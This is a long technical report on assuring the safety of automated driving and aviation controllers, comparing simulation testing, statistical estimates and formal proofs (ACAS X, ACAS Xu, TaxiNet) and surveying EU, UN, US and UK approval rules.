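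Limiting the probability of each missing type also leaves their total open. If 10,000 different types each make up one in a million scenarios, none of them is common, but together they account for 1% of traffic. The Good–Turing estimate addresses this total:

probability that the next scenario is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / scenarios recorded

Suppose a developer sorts 1,000 cut-ins into types, and 12 types appear exactly once. If the developer sets aside one cut-in, its type is missing from the other 999 only if that cut-in is the sole example of its type. This is true of 12 of the 1,000, so the chance that the next cut-in is of a new type is about 1.2%.

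*STADS* (2018) applies the estimate to fuzzing, which tests software with huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs to an image-processing library, 447 paths through the code had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would find a new path was 7 in a million. After 24 hours, that chance was 0.8 in a million. The estimate applies only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate, and it becomes biased if the search learns from earlier results.

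The estimate is also uncertain. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives a worst-case mean squared error of at most 0.6179/n for n samples. For 1,000 cut-ins, this bound corresponds to a typical error of 2.5 percentage points, twice the estimate, though the error is probably much smaller when few types are rare. A type that has appeared only once is not well tested either, and *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends missing mass estimation to conditions with too few observations.

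Both approaches assume independent samples from the whole ODD. Hauer and colleagues point out that collecting more data in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal scenarios that occur in the mountains.

### Between the tested points

To claim that a controller has no failures anywhere in a range, the developer has to account for the cases between the tests. Controller A finishes the 20-metre cut-in with 2.7 metres to spare at a closing speed of 10 metres per second. If this margin changes by at most 3 metres for each change of 1 metre per second in closing speed, that one run rules out failure at every speed from 9.1 to 10.9 metres per second.

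A simple braking rule can meet this smoothness assumption, but a neural network may not. At 10.4 metres per second, the network might misclassify the other car as staying in its lane and brake half a second later. The controlled car would lose 5.2 metres and collide, even though this speed is within the range that the run had supposedly shown to be safe.

The developer can look for such jumps by running many pairs of nearly identical cases. A large jump disproves the assumption. If none appears, there may still be one between a pair that wasn't tested, so the largest change in the tests is only a lower limit on the largest change anywhere.

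*Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) measures coverage as the share of the scenario space's volume that the developer has verified as safe. The total volume is the product of the widths of all the parameter ranges. Individual test points have no volume, so without a proof or a smoothness assumption, even a million runs over continuous ranges cover 0%. High coverage is also hard to reach when there are many parameters, since verifying 90% of the range of each of 20 parameters covers only 12% of the volume.

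### Unknown hazardous scenarios

ISO 21448 deals with risks that arise even though no component has broken, for instance because a camera does not work well facing a low sun. It divides scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The developer tries to shrink both hazardous areas.

When a search reveals that the controller ignores slow cut-ins, an unknown hazardous scenario becomes a known one. Fixing the fault moves the scenario into the known, non-hazardous category.

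The unknown hazardous area is the hardest to measure. The Good–Turing estimate covers all unseen types, hazardous or not, so it is a rough upper bound for the hazardous ones. But it misses unknown hazards within familiar types. For example, any list of conditions for TaxiNet would include a clear afternoon, but nobody knew that the aircraft's own shadow would cause the network to make errors.

### Failure rates too low to test

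A common target for catastrophic failures in airliners is fewer than one per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this rate with 95% confidence would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. In 1993, Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical testing could not establish such rates for life-critical software. Combining separately written programs did not solve the problem, because nobody could show by experiment that the programs would fail independently at such low rates.

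Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year using Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief and updates it with new evidence. If the assessor initially knows nothing about the failure rate, then after t failure-free hours the probability of another s hours without failure is t/(t + s). For example, after 1,000 failure-free hours, the probability of another 1,000 is only 50%.

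Simulation can cover more hours, and importance sampling can estimate very small probabilities, but the simulator and the assumed traffic would have to be accurate enough to support estimates that small.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues respond by using evidence from before the road test. Their conservative Bayesian method asks the assessor for only a few beliefs, such as 90% confidence that the car meets a strict engineering goal, and then assumes the least favourable distribution consistent with them. If n miles pass without a failure, the confidence that the failure rate is no higher than p is at least

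θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here ε is the engineering goal and θ is the assessor's initial confidence that the car meets it. Suppose that p is Kalra and Paddock's benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and the goal is 100 times lower. The distance needed for 95% confidence is then:

| Initial confidence in the goal | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
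| 90% | 69 million |

Strong earlier evidence can therefore cut Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles by about three quarters, to 69 million. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from simulation, the record of similar systems, or a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means. An assessor who does not accept the 90% figure has no reason to accept the lower mileage.

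The advantage can disappear after a single death. If the lowest conceivable rate is 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, the distance required with 90% initial confidence rises to about 1.6 billion miles, compared with 435 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Under the least favourable distribution, a car that meets the goal is now almost perfect, so a death is strong evidence that the car does not meet it. The method also does not make the airliner target testable, because testing would still take about 86,000 years with 90% initial confidence and a goal 100 times stricter than the target.

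### How companies decide that they have tested enough

Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed nine experts from nine companies in six countries. None described an established method for deciding when scenario coverage is sufficient. They combined requirements, coverage figures, mileage targets and certification results with engineering experience, and some said that time and budget also limited how much they tested. One used structured safety arguments but still found it hard to define "safe enough". (UN rules contain coverage requirements too, which the next section but one describes.)

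Nine people are a small sample, and the researchers found seven of them through existing contacts. Other companies may have better methods that they don't discuss. But the interviews fit the rest of the evidence, since every measure above depends on a list, a distribution or an assumption that someone has to choose.

### Wording the claim

A badly worded claim might read:

> The controller passed 10,000 simulated cut-ins and achieved 100% scenario coverage.

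It does not say which version drove, where the cases came from, what counted as a pass or what the 100% refers to. A better version, for a campaign that did the work, would be:

> In 10,000 independent simulated cut-ins, version 4.2 of the controller had no collision that the simpler UN simulated driver would have avoided. The cases come from a distribution fitted to daytime recordings of dry German motorways. They include only closing speeds up to 10 metres per second, the range in which track tests support the simulator. With 95% confidence, the controller fails in fewer than 3 in 10,000 such cut-ins in this simulator. A separate set of 50 tests included all 4,750 pairs of parameter values, but not all triples. About 1.2% of cut-ins on these roads may be of types missing from the recordings. These results do not cover rain, darkness, higher closing speeds or later versions of the software.

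## Comparing test results with formal proofs on the same systems

Testing leaves the cases between test points unchecked. A proof can cover them, but only for a simplified model of the system. Researchers have both simulated and formally analysed the collision avoidance system ACAS X. They have also built proofs for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, and for neural networks that steer a taxiing aircraft using camera images.

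### ACAS X

Engineers usually summarise encounter simulations as a risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 simulated encounters end in a near mid-air collision without the system and 150 with it. The risk ratio is 0.15. But 30 of the 150 could be encounters that would have ended safely if the system had stayed silent, and the ratio does not reveal them. (The reduction of 17% to 54% mentioned earlier corresponds to ratios of 0.46 to 0.83, with TCAS as the baseline instead of no system.)

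Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, looked for a guarantee instead of an average. They asked when following an ACAS X advisory rules out a near mid-air collision altogether. ACAS X chooses its advice from a table with 29,212,664 regions, which is too large to verify directly. They therefore worked out from the physics where the other aircraft has to be for an advisory to be safe, and compared these safe regions with the table's advice. Their model makes several assumptions:

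- Seen from above, both aircraft fly straight at constant speed, and the other aircraft's vertical speed does not change.
- The pilot follows the advisory within a set delay and with at least a set acceleration.
- The system knows all positions and speeds exactly.

Suppose two aircraft fly level towards each other, 10,000 feet apart and closing at 500 feet per second. The system tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) or more. The worst case is the slowest climb that still obeys, with an acceleration of a quarter of g, or 8.05 feet per second squared. The aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally after 19 seconds, and by then the climbing one has gained

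25 × 19 − 25² / (2 × 8.05) ≈ 436 feet

A near mid-air collision requires a vertical separation of less than 100 feet. The advisory is therefore safe if the other aircraft starts less than 336 feet above or anywhere below.

Jeannin and colleagues proved the general version, for all distances, speeds and accelerations, with KeYmaera, a program that checks mathematical proofs about moving systems. They also proved a version in which the pilot responds late. If the pilot may take 5 seconds to respond and may accelerate downwards at up to 0.5 g before then, the advisory in the example is safe only if the other aircraft starts about 640 feet lower. A proof has to allow for such a pilot, however unlikely, whereas a simulation can weight each response by its probability.

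They then compared the immediate-response version with a July 2014 version of the table in 4,461,600 head-on situations. The first advisory did not meet the safety condition in 44,306 of them (1.0%, although the paper prints 1.2%). In 11,524 of these, the aircraft were already too close for any advisory to work. In the other 32,782, a different advisory would have been safe.

In one example, the other aircraft is 4,000 feet away horizontally and 600 feet higher. It descends at 1,500 feet per minute while the pilot's own aircraft climbs at 1,980, and the horizontal gap closes at 200 feet per second. If neither pilot does anything, the aircraft cross in altitude after about 10 seconds, while still some 1,900 feet apart horizontally, and pass safely. But ACAS X issues an advisory not to climb. If the pilot levels off, the two aircraft are at almost the same altitude when the horizontal gap closes.

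Such a case is not necessarily a fault, because ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice later. It sometimes starts with a mild advisory to avoid disturbing the pilot. A later extension of the proof therefore allows for a second advisory. Checking all 648 billion points stored in a newer table took about 8 days on 480 processor cores and still found 32 million to 899 million counterexamples, depending on how the pilot responded. A check that considered only the first advisory found about 15 billion counterexamples among 196 billion points.

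The theorem holds for every encounter that meets its assumptions, but the comparison with the table is still a test, since it covers only the chosen points. (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) continued the work on ACAS X proofs in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, using hybrid games, in which players with different goals control parts of the system.)

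The ACAS X team had already found some of the same problems by simulation. The formal comparison also showed where another advisory would have been safe, which a single failed simulation does not show. But stress tests with three aircraft found contradictory coordination messages, a failure that cannot occur in a model with two aircraft and no messages.

### ACAS Xu: proofs about single outputs

ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft to turn instead of climb or descend. Because its lookup table was large, researchers proposed replacing it with 45 neural networks that together take up about a thousandth of the space. Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. The previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network runs.

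In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a tool that can prove statements about a single output of these networks. One such statement is that the network orders a turn if the other aircraft is directly ahead and coming closer.

The proof has to cover infinitely many inputs. This is possible because each neuron computes max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, so the neuron either outputs zero or passes z on unchanged. Suppose a tiny network has one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

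y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

To prove that y never exceeds 1.5, a tool might first bound each term separately. Each is at most 1, so y is at most 2, which is too loose a bound to prove the claim. The tool then splits the problem into two cases. If x is positive, the second term is zero and y is at most 1. If x is negative, the first term is zero and y is again at most 1, which completes the proof. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, too many to check one by one, so practical tools use bounds to rule out most of them together.

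Early tools took between seconds and days to resolve queries about these networks, and some runs never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports much faster results. The competition included 186 queries built on the ten original ACAS Xu properties, and each query had a limit of 116 seconds. Three tools resolved all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. A counterexample here is an input for which a network gives advice that violates a property, not necessarily a collision.

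### From one output to a whole flight

A network can also satisfy such a property and still steer its aircraft into another one. For example, it might command a left turn whenever the other aircraft is straight ahead. One second later, when the other aircraft is slightly to the right, it might command a right turn. Its aircraft would then zigzag and keep flying almost straight at the other aircraft.

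A proof has to cover the closed loop to rule this out. Reachability analysis does so by computing all the states the system could be in after each step. Suppose a taxiing aircraft starts 1 to 2 metres left of the centreline, and the bounds on its controller's output imply that it moves 0.2 to 0.5 metres to the right each second. After one second it is 0.5 to 1.8 metres left of the centreline, and after two seconds 0 to 1.6 metres. If the range never includes the taxiway's edge, the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

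However, the range widens by 0.3 metres each second, because the calculation combines extreme positions with extreme movements even if no real run has both. After 20 seconds it would be 7 metres wide, and might include the edge of the taxiway even though the real aircraft never goes there.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards instead. Their method has four steps:

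1. Divide all near mid-air collisions into small groups with similar positions, speeds and headings.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Keep only the earlier states in which the networks would have given the advice that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat until no earlier states are left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active.

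A chain of states that reaches that distance is a path from normal flight to a collision. If no chain reaches it, the system is safe under the assumptions.

Bak and Tran also rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. This leaves a finite number of input combinations, so the method can run the network on each one instead of analysing its neurons. It works for a network of any size, but only if the network has few input variables, since the number of combinations grows quickly with each added variable. The proof applies only to a controller with the rounding built in.

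The analysis used assumptions that made the task easy for the system. The other aircraft flies straight, both keep a constant speed, the sensors have no noise, and the controlled aircraft follows every advisory exactly and immediately. Collisions are checked for once a second. Even so, the analysis could not prove the system safe over its full range of speeds. Making the rounding finer eventually revealed cases in which the original networks, without rounding, also led to collisions. With tighter limits on the controlled aircraft's speed, the analysis proved the rounded system safe.

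The collisions are strong evidence against these networks, because neither noisy sensors nor a slow response can explain them. They are weaker evidence about later versions of ACAS Xu, since the networks replaced the table of an early prototype. The positive result also covers less than it seems to, because a real intruder may turn.

### Taxiing without a camera

A few numbers describe the state of an ACAS Xu encounter, but a camera image has hundreds or thousands of pixels. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) point out in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* that there is no established way to describe mathematically all the images a real camera might record.

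*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaces the camera with a neural network that generates images of the taxiway. Connecting this generator to the controller produces a single network with so few inputs that reachability analysis can handle it. The paper uses this combined network to verify how an aircraft taxis in closed loop. A VNN-COMP benchmark based on the network has about 203,000 parameters and four inputs: the distance from the centreline, the heading error, and two numbers representing variations in the surroundings.

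This kind of proof covers every position and heading in the chosen range, including those between the test points, but only for images that the generator can produce. If the generator never includes the aircraft's own shadow, for example, a proof for all four inputs will miss the weakness that simulation found in TaxiNet, a network that does the same job. The generator is in effect another simulator, so the developer has to compare its images with real ones.

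*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, the earlier work on TaxiNet, instead leaves out the vision network and derives a condition that the network's outputs must satisfy for the aircraft to stay safe. Tests can then check whether the real network meets this condition, or a monitor can check it during operation.

A failed proof does not mean that the system is unsafe. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), an existing method failed to prove that a taxiing aircraft was safe after 3 seconds if it started up to 9 metres from the centreline and up to 10 degrees off course. A new method that analyses two control steps together proved safety for the same controller. A developer therefore needs a concrete counterexample before concluding that the controller is unsafe.

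### The size of network that tools can handle

Most verification questions about image networks concern local robustness, meaning that no small change to one image changes the network's output. For example, a tool might prove that a network still classifies a traffic sign correctly if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 of the brightness range. The proof does not cover another photograph of the same sign, or a shadow that darkens part of the image by more than this.

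The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 questions of various kinds. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, answered 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but the questions about it included some that changed only a single pixel. Other results show that the number of inputs can matter more than the size of the network:

| Subject of the questions | Parameters | Inputs | Answered by the best tool |
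|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety of simple controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Generated images of a vehicle ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Classification of small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The percentages do not describe typical questions. For instance, the organisers of the photograph benchmark removed the easiest cases. The best tool resolved 38 of the 60 image questions in a deliberately difficult set. One network in that set classified 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for only 66.0%, even with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

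The controller questions are closest to a closed-loop safety proof. Each network includes the controller, the physics and a "safety certificate", a learned function that marks some states as safe. The tool has to prove that every marked state in the range satisfies the safety limits and leads to another marked state. If so, a system that starts in a marked state stays safe indefinitely, and the tool doesn't have to compute a widening range of possible states. The certificate passed in 6 of the 12 cases, and the tools found a counterexample in the other 6.

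These results go well beyond the ACAS Xu networks, but they do not make it feasible to verify a complete learned driving system. Its camera images have far more than 3,072 values, and they change with every action the system takes.

A proof is also only as reliable as the software that produced it. Ladner and colleagues counted 955 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples from one tool, 94 from the fourth-placed tool, and one from α,β-CROWN. The tool with 955 had a bug in the last step of reporting counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none on the list, although Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that other software can check. An assessor who receives a proof today should at least ask whether a second tool gives the same result.

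### Placing both in a safety argument

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might use tests and formal methods together. Its method, AMLAS-RL, adapts an existing method for assuring machine learning to controllers trained by trial and error. Each of its six stages, from defining the safety requirements to deployment, produces part of the safety argument and the evidence for it. If the evidence contradicts a requirement, the developer returns to an earlier stage.

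The example is a simulated wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out. It should succeed in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions. A separate verification team, whose plans the developers cannot see, checks the trained controller in three ways. It runs 500 random trials and 250 trials that start close to the obstacle. It also builds a simplified model of the vehicle's behaviour and uses the model checker PRISM to calculate the probability of each outcome over all paths through the model.

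| | Random trials | Trials near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle meets the requirements in both the random trials and the model checker's analysis, but it fails two of them in the trials near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore recommend revising the training and test plans. The agreement between the random trials and the model checker is weaker support than it looks, because the model's probabilities came from 5,000 simulated trials, so an error in the simulator would make both results wrong in the same way.

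The measured values are also close to the required limits. With 500 trials, a success rate of 60.8% has a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 65%, so the trials do not establish that the true rate meets the required 60%. An average of 15.5 time steps in unsafe zones does not show that every mission stays below 20.

In the formal model, state 2 means that the vehicle has hit the obstacle and state 3 means that it has reached the goal, but the printed formulas swap them. As printed, they require a collision in at least 60% of missions and success in at most 10%. This is probably a misprint, since the reported results fit the intended formulas. A model checker would not catch such a mistake, because it checks whatever formula it is given, but a few ordinary test runs can catch it with little effort.

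### What to claim, and how to combine the evidence

Tests and proofs support different claims:

| Claim | Simulation tests | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| The controller can fail | One run that others can repeat | A counterexample that also fails in the original system |
| It cannot fail anywhere in a range | Only with a further assumption, such as smoothness | Yes, for the model and its assumptions |
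| It fails at a certain rate | Yes, for the assumed traffic and simulator | Only if the model includes probabilities |
| The model matches reality | Only by comparison with real runs | No |

A proof can support a failure rate if tests and recordings show how often its assumptions hold:

P(failure) ≤ P(an assumption is false) + P(the case is outside the proven range)

The hand-written braking rule from the first section relies on assumptions about the brakes and the other car's speed. If those assumptions are false in 1 of every 1,000 cut-ins, and the gap is too short for the rule in another 1 in 1,000, then at most 2 of every 1,000 cut-ins end in a collision. The developer can simulate only those 2 in 1,000 cases, and if 5% of them end in a collision, the estimated collision rate falls to 1 in 10,000 cut-ins.

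The 1% of ACAS X situations that failed the comparison could not serve as such a bound, because the grid points are not equally likely in flight. For a learned controller, the approach also requires a provably safe part, such as a simple braking rule that overrides the network in an emergency.

Proofs and tests can also inform each other. Testers ran difficult encounters from the ACAS X counterexamples on the full system, where later advisories resolved many of them. If a test fails within the range a proof covers, either one of the proof's assumptions was false in that run or its model of the system is wrong.

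Test results and proofs also differ in how much can be reused after the software changes. Jeannin and colleagues can reuse their safe regions when the ACAS X table changes, because the regions depend only on the aircraft and the pilot, so they have to repeat only the comparison with the new table. A proof about the weights of a neural network no longer applies once the network is retrained, so the developer has to repeat the proof as well as the tests.

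## Presenting test evidence to road vehicle authorities

In the EU, Japan and many other countries, a manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell a new kind of vehicle. A government authority, or a testing organisation that it appoints (a technical service), examines one design, and the approval covers every vehicle built to it. The authority can measure a headlight's performance directly, but no test programme it could run itself would cover a learned controller's whole ODD, so it mostly judges evidence that the manufacturer has produced.

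### The EU regulation on driverless vehicles

Regulation 2022/1426 applies to fully automated vehicles in three uses: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, driving a predefined route between fixed end points, and parking in predefined facilities. It would cover a driverless minibus on a fixed motorway route, which would encounter the cut-ins described earlier. The regulation allows a switch between manual and automated driving only at a standstill, so it would not cover a private car that takes over from its driver at 108 km/h.

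The European Commission considers performance requirements and tests insufficient on their own for systems this complex. The manufacturer also has to document that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios and throughout the system's lifetime. In its original 2022 form, the regulation sets out:

- a safety management system, meaning the manufacturer's procedures for keeping the vehicle safe from design to retirement
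- the parameters that manufacturers and authorities use for the traffic scenarios
- criteria for judging whether the manufacturer's safety concept deals with the relevant scenarios, hazards and risks
- criteria for judging the manufacturer's test results, particularly those from virtual toolchains (the simulator and the software around it)
- the data that the manufacturer has to report once the vehicles are in use.

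Common scenario parameters prevent a manufacturer from testing only gentle cut-ins and claiming the tests are complete. The regulation also classes scenarios as nominal, critical or failure. A slower car moving in well ahead is a nominal scenario. The same cut-in is a critical scenario if low sun shines into the camera, and a failure scenario if the camera breaks down during it. The regulation's definition of operational safety includes hazards that arise without a broken component, such as missed detections, and lists shadows among the possible causes. A road vehicle with TaxiNet's weakness would therefore have a safety problem under this definition.

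In the application form, the manufacturer must explain how it selected its nominal, critical and failure scenarios and which acceptance criteria, methods and tools it used. It must also state that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks. The authority or its technical service then assesses the vehicle against the technical specifications. The manufacturer must define an identification number for the software relevant to the approval, which helps an assessor check that the version on the road is the one that was tested.

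The Commission's Joint Research Centre has written guidance on the regulation, including sections on setting a safety threshold and on how scenario tests fit with other evidence. The Commission has amended the regulation since 2022, so a manufacturer applying now has to work from the consolidated version of 24 March 2026.

### Two UN texts with different legal force

The UN forum for vehicle rules adopted two parallel texts in June 2026 because countries belong to different treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains the difference. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement and binds the countries that apply it, which recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It is a template that each country can decide whether to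 turn into national law.

The two texts share a technical foundation. Their scope includes driverless taxis and systems that let drivers stop watching the road on a motorway but may ask them to take over. It excludes ordinary driver assistance, where the driver has to supervise throughout.

Twelve parties, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and China, voted for GTR 26 on 24 June and three abstained, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of draft Regulation 185 on 30 July. It could become law at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months of the notification.

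The UN working party on automated vehicles planned to submit an accompanying guidance document for possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The first manufacturers to apply under Regulation 185 may therefore have only a draft to work from. GlobalAutoRegs notes that the guidance adds no new obligations, but it matters because the rules leave much to the assessor's judgment. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

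### From the audit to the reports from the road

Under the new UN rules, the evidence about a cut-in would go through roughly these stages:

1. **Audit of the management system.** Auditors check how the company works. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note on the draft GTR, mentions periodic independent audits, both internal and external. In the cut-in campaign, they might ask who decides that a simulated crash was unavoidable, and whether anyone reruns the old tests after retraining.
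2. **Safety case.** The manufacturer has to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A claim about cut-ins might rest on a comparison with a reference driver model, and the assessor needs to know which one.
3. **Tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads.** The manufacturer also has to show that its test environments are credible, for which it can use ISO/PAS 34506.
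4. **Confirmatory tests.** The assessor chooses some scenarios and checks whether the vehicle performs as the safety case claims.
5. **In-service monitoring and reporting.** After approval, the manufacturer monitors its vehicles and reports significant safety events to the authority.

The assessor's choice of scenarios matters most at the fourth stage. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an explanation of the relevant paragraph that the European Commission proposed in April 2026. Under this proposal, the assessor may use the system description, the safety concept and the claims in the safety case to select scenarios inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. For example, the assessor might test a system built for dry roads in rain, to check whether it detects that it has left its ODD and reaches a safe state.

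A small number of confirmatory tests cannot establish a low failure rate. If an assessor draws 20 cut-ins at random and the controller passes them all, the assessor can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails in fewer than 14% of such cases. The tests are much better at exposing unreliable evidence. If the manufacturer's simulator gave the wrong verdict in one case out of five, 20 track tests would have a 99% chance of revealing at least one mismatch, provided the track verdicts were right. The assessor can raise this chance by choosing cases close to the boundary between passing and failing.

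The Commission's proposal also allows confirmatory tests in simulation, within the scope and capability of the toolchain. Such tests can show that the manufacturer reported its results correctly and did not leave out bad ones. But if the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator, and that simulator makes the brakes too strong, the assessor's results will have the same error. At least some of the tests have to take place on a track.

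### Whether coverage targets are compulsory

Foretellix, a company that sells software for measuring test coverage, claims that Regulation 185 makes coverage metrics and targets a condition of approval. In Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, it quotes seven provisions in support. The quotations support some of its claims better than others:

| Foretellix's claim | Wording it quotes | Assessment |
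|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer needs metrics and targets | Test plans explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage" | Supported, but the manufacturer proposes them |
| Poor coverage can sink a safety case | The evidence "provides reasonable coverage of foreseeable operating conditions and events" | Supported, though the assessor has to decide what is reasonable |
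| Coverage must measure both the scenarios and the driving skills demonstrated | Coverage "can be measured" on both | Overstated, since "can" is not "must" |
| Miles driven are not evidence | None | Unsupported, since real-world tests are one of the three required kinds |

The quoted provisions require a manufacturer to set and justify a coverage target, but they do not specify a minimum percentage. Other descriptions of the rules are consistent with this. Inside Global Tech expected regulators to audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis for coverage of reasonably foreseeable conditions, and Sidley noted that the draft GTR does not rely on explicit performance metrics. A manufacturer should still check the quotations against the official text, because Foretellix cites one paragraph as 5.3.2.13 and the next as 7.3.2.14. It may have taken the first number from the GTR, where the sections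 seem to be numbered differently.

A target that a manufacturer chooses for itself can be very easy to meet. Suppose that an ODD includes day and night, dry and wet roads, and light and heavy traffic. One drive on a dry day in light traffic and another on a wet night in heavy traffic include all six conditions, so one manufacturer could report 100% coverage. Another could count the eight possible combinations and report 25% for the same two drives. Both would have a methodology, a metric and a target, so an assessor would have to ask what each percentage refers to in order to see that the evidence is identical.

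According to Foretellix, the manufacturer must also find scenarios by data-driven, knowledge-driven and stochastic methods, which correspond roughly to recorded traffic, expert analysis and random sampling. It must also explore the parameter space with appropriate techniques. These could presumably include falsification and adaptive stress testing, although Foretellix does not mention either in its account. The assessor considers the combined coverage of simulation, track and road tests, so a manufacturer can use track tests to fill a gap left by the simulator.

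The wording of Regulation 185 may change. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists papers that governments submitted to the drafting group in October 2026. In one, the United Kingdom identifies requirements with no matching assessment provision, and vice versa, and asks whether to keep, align, simplify or remove the assessment section. Three of Foretellix's seven quotations come from that section, including the one that makes reasonable coverage a criterion for accepting the safety case.

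### No separate place for formal proofs

The official summaries of the UN texts list simulation, track and road tests but no formal proofs. The recitals and articles of the EU regulation do not mention proofs either, although its application form allows for methods other than software and laboratory tests. Nothing in these passages forbids a manufacturer from submitting a proof, and a safety case can contain any evidence that supports its claims. But the passages give proofs no special weight and do not exempt a manufacturer that has one from testing.

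A manufacturer with a proof like the one for the hand-written braking rule could sensibly concentrate its track tests on the proof's assumptions, such as the strength of the brakes. The assessor would still have to decide how many cut-in tests the proof replaces, so the manufacturer should ask the authority before cutting its test programme.

### The United States, UL 4600 and the United Kingdom

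American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and in May 2026 no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force, according to Inside Global Tech. No federal approval therefore requires a manufacturer to present a complete safety case.

The United States voted for GTR 26 but does not have to adopt it. Before the vote, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) invited comments on whether the draft was technically feasible, whether it conflicted with existing American standards and how it would affect innovation. The AAMVA (2026), which represents the officials who run vehicle registration and driver licensing, supported the draft's performance-based approach. Because the United States voted in favour, it is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of the GTR, but it can decide against adoption if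 it explains why in writing.

NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until 31 July 2027 on a list of possible chapters, including safety cases, safety management systems and advanced testing methods. It also collects incident reports on automated driving and driver assistance. In 2026 it sought approval to continue collecting them for three years with reduced reporting requirements, intended to lighten the burden and focus on safety-critical information. Fewer reports could make it harder to check a manufacturer's failure estimate against what happens on the road.

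The closest American equivalent to the UN approach is UL 4600, a voluntary standard for evaluating autonomous products. It is also organised around a safety case and sets no pass mark for the vehicle's driving. MITRE's *Advancing the Use of Simulation in ADS Safety Assurance* (2024) cites it when reporting that many people in industry, research and government want simulation to play a larger role in such safety cases. A company that follows UL 4600 can have an independent assessor review the result, but the assessor cannot keep the car off the road, whereas the authority can refuse approval under Regulation 185.

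| Rules | Legal force | Who judges the evidence | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU 2022/1426 | Binding throughout the EU, for three uses | Approval authority or its technical service | In force |
| UN Regulation 185 | Binding on countries that apply it | Type approval authority | In force from the end of January 2027 at the earliest |
| GTR 26 | Template for national law | Depends on the country | Established on 24 June 2026 |
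| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Independent assessor | No federal rule requires it |

The United Kingdom helped lead the drafting group and voted for GTR 26. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same benchmark as the UN rules, the safety of careful and competent human drivers. In October 2026 the UK and its approval agency asked whether a supplier could get approval for a driving system separately from any particular car. Separate approval would avoid repeating the assessment for every car model that uses the system, but they saw a risk that companies would withhold information from each other and that legal responsibility would be unclear.

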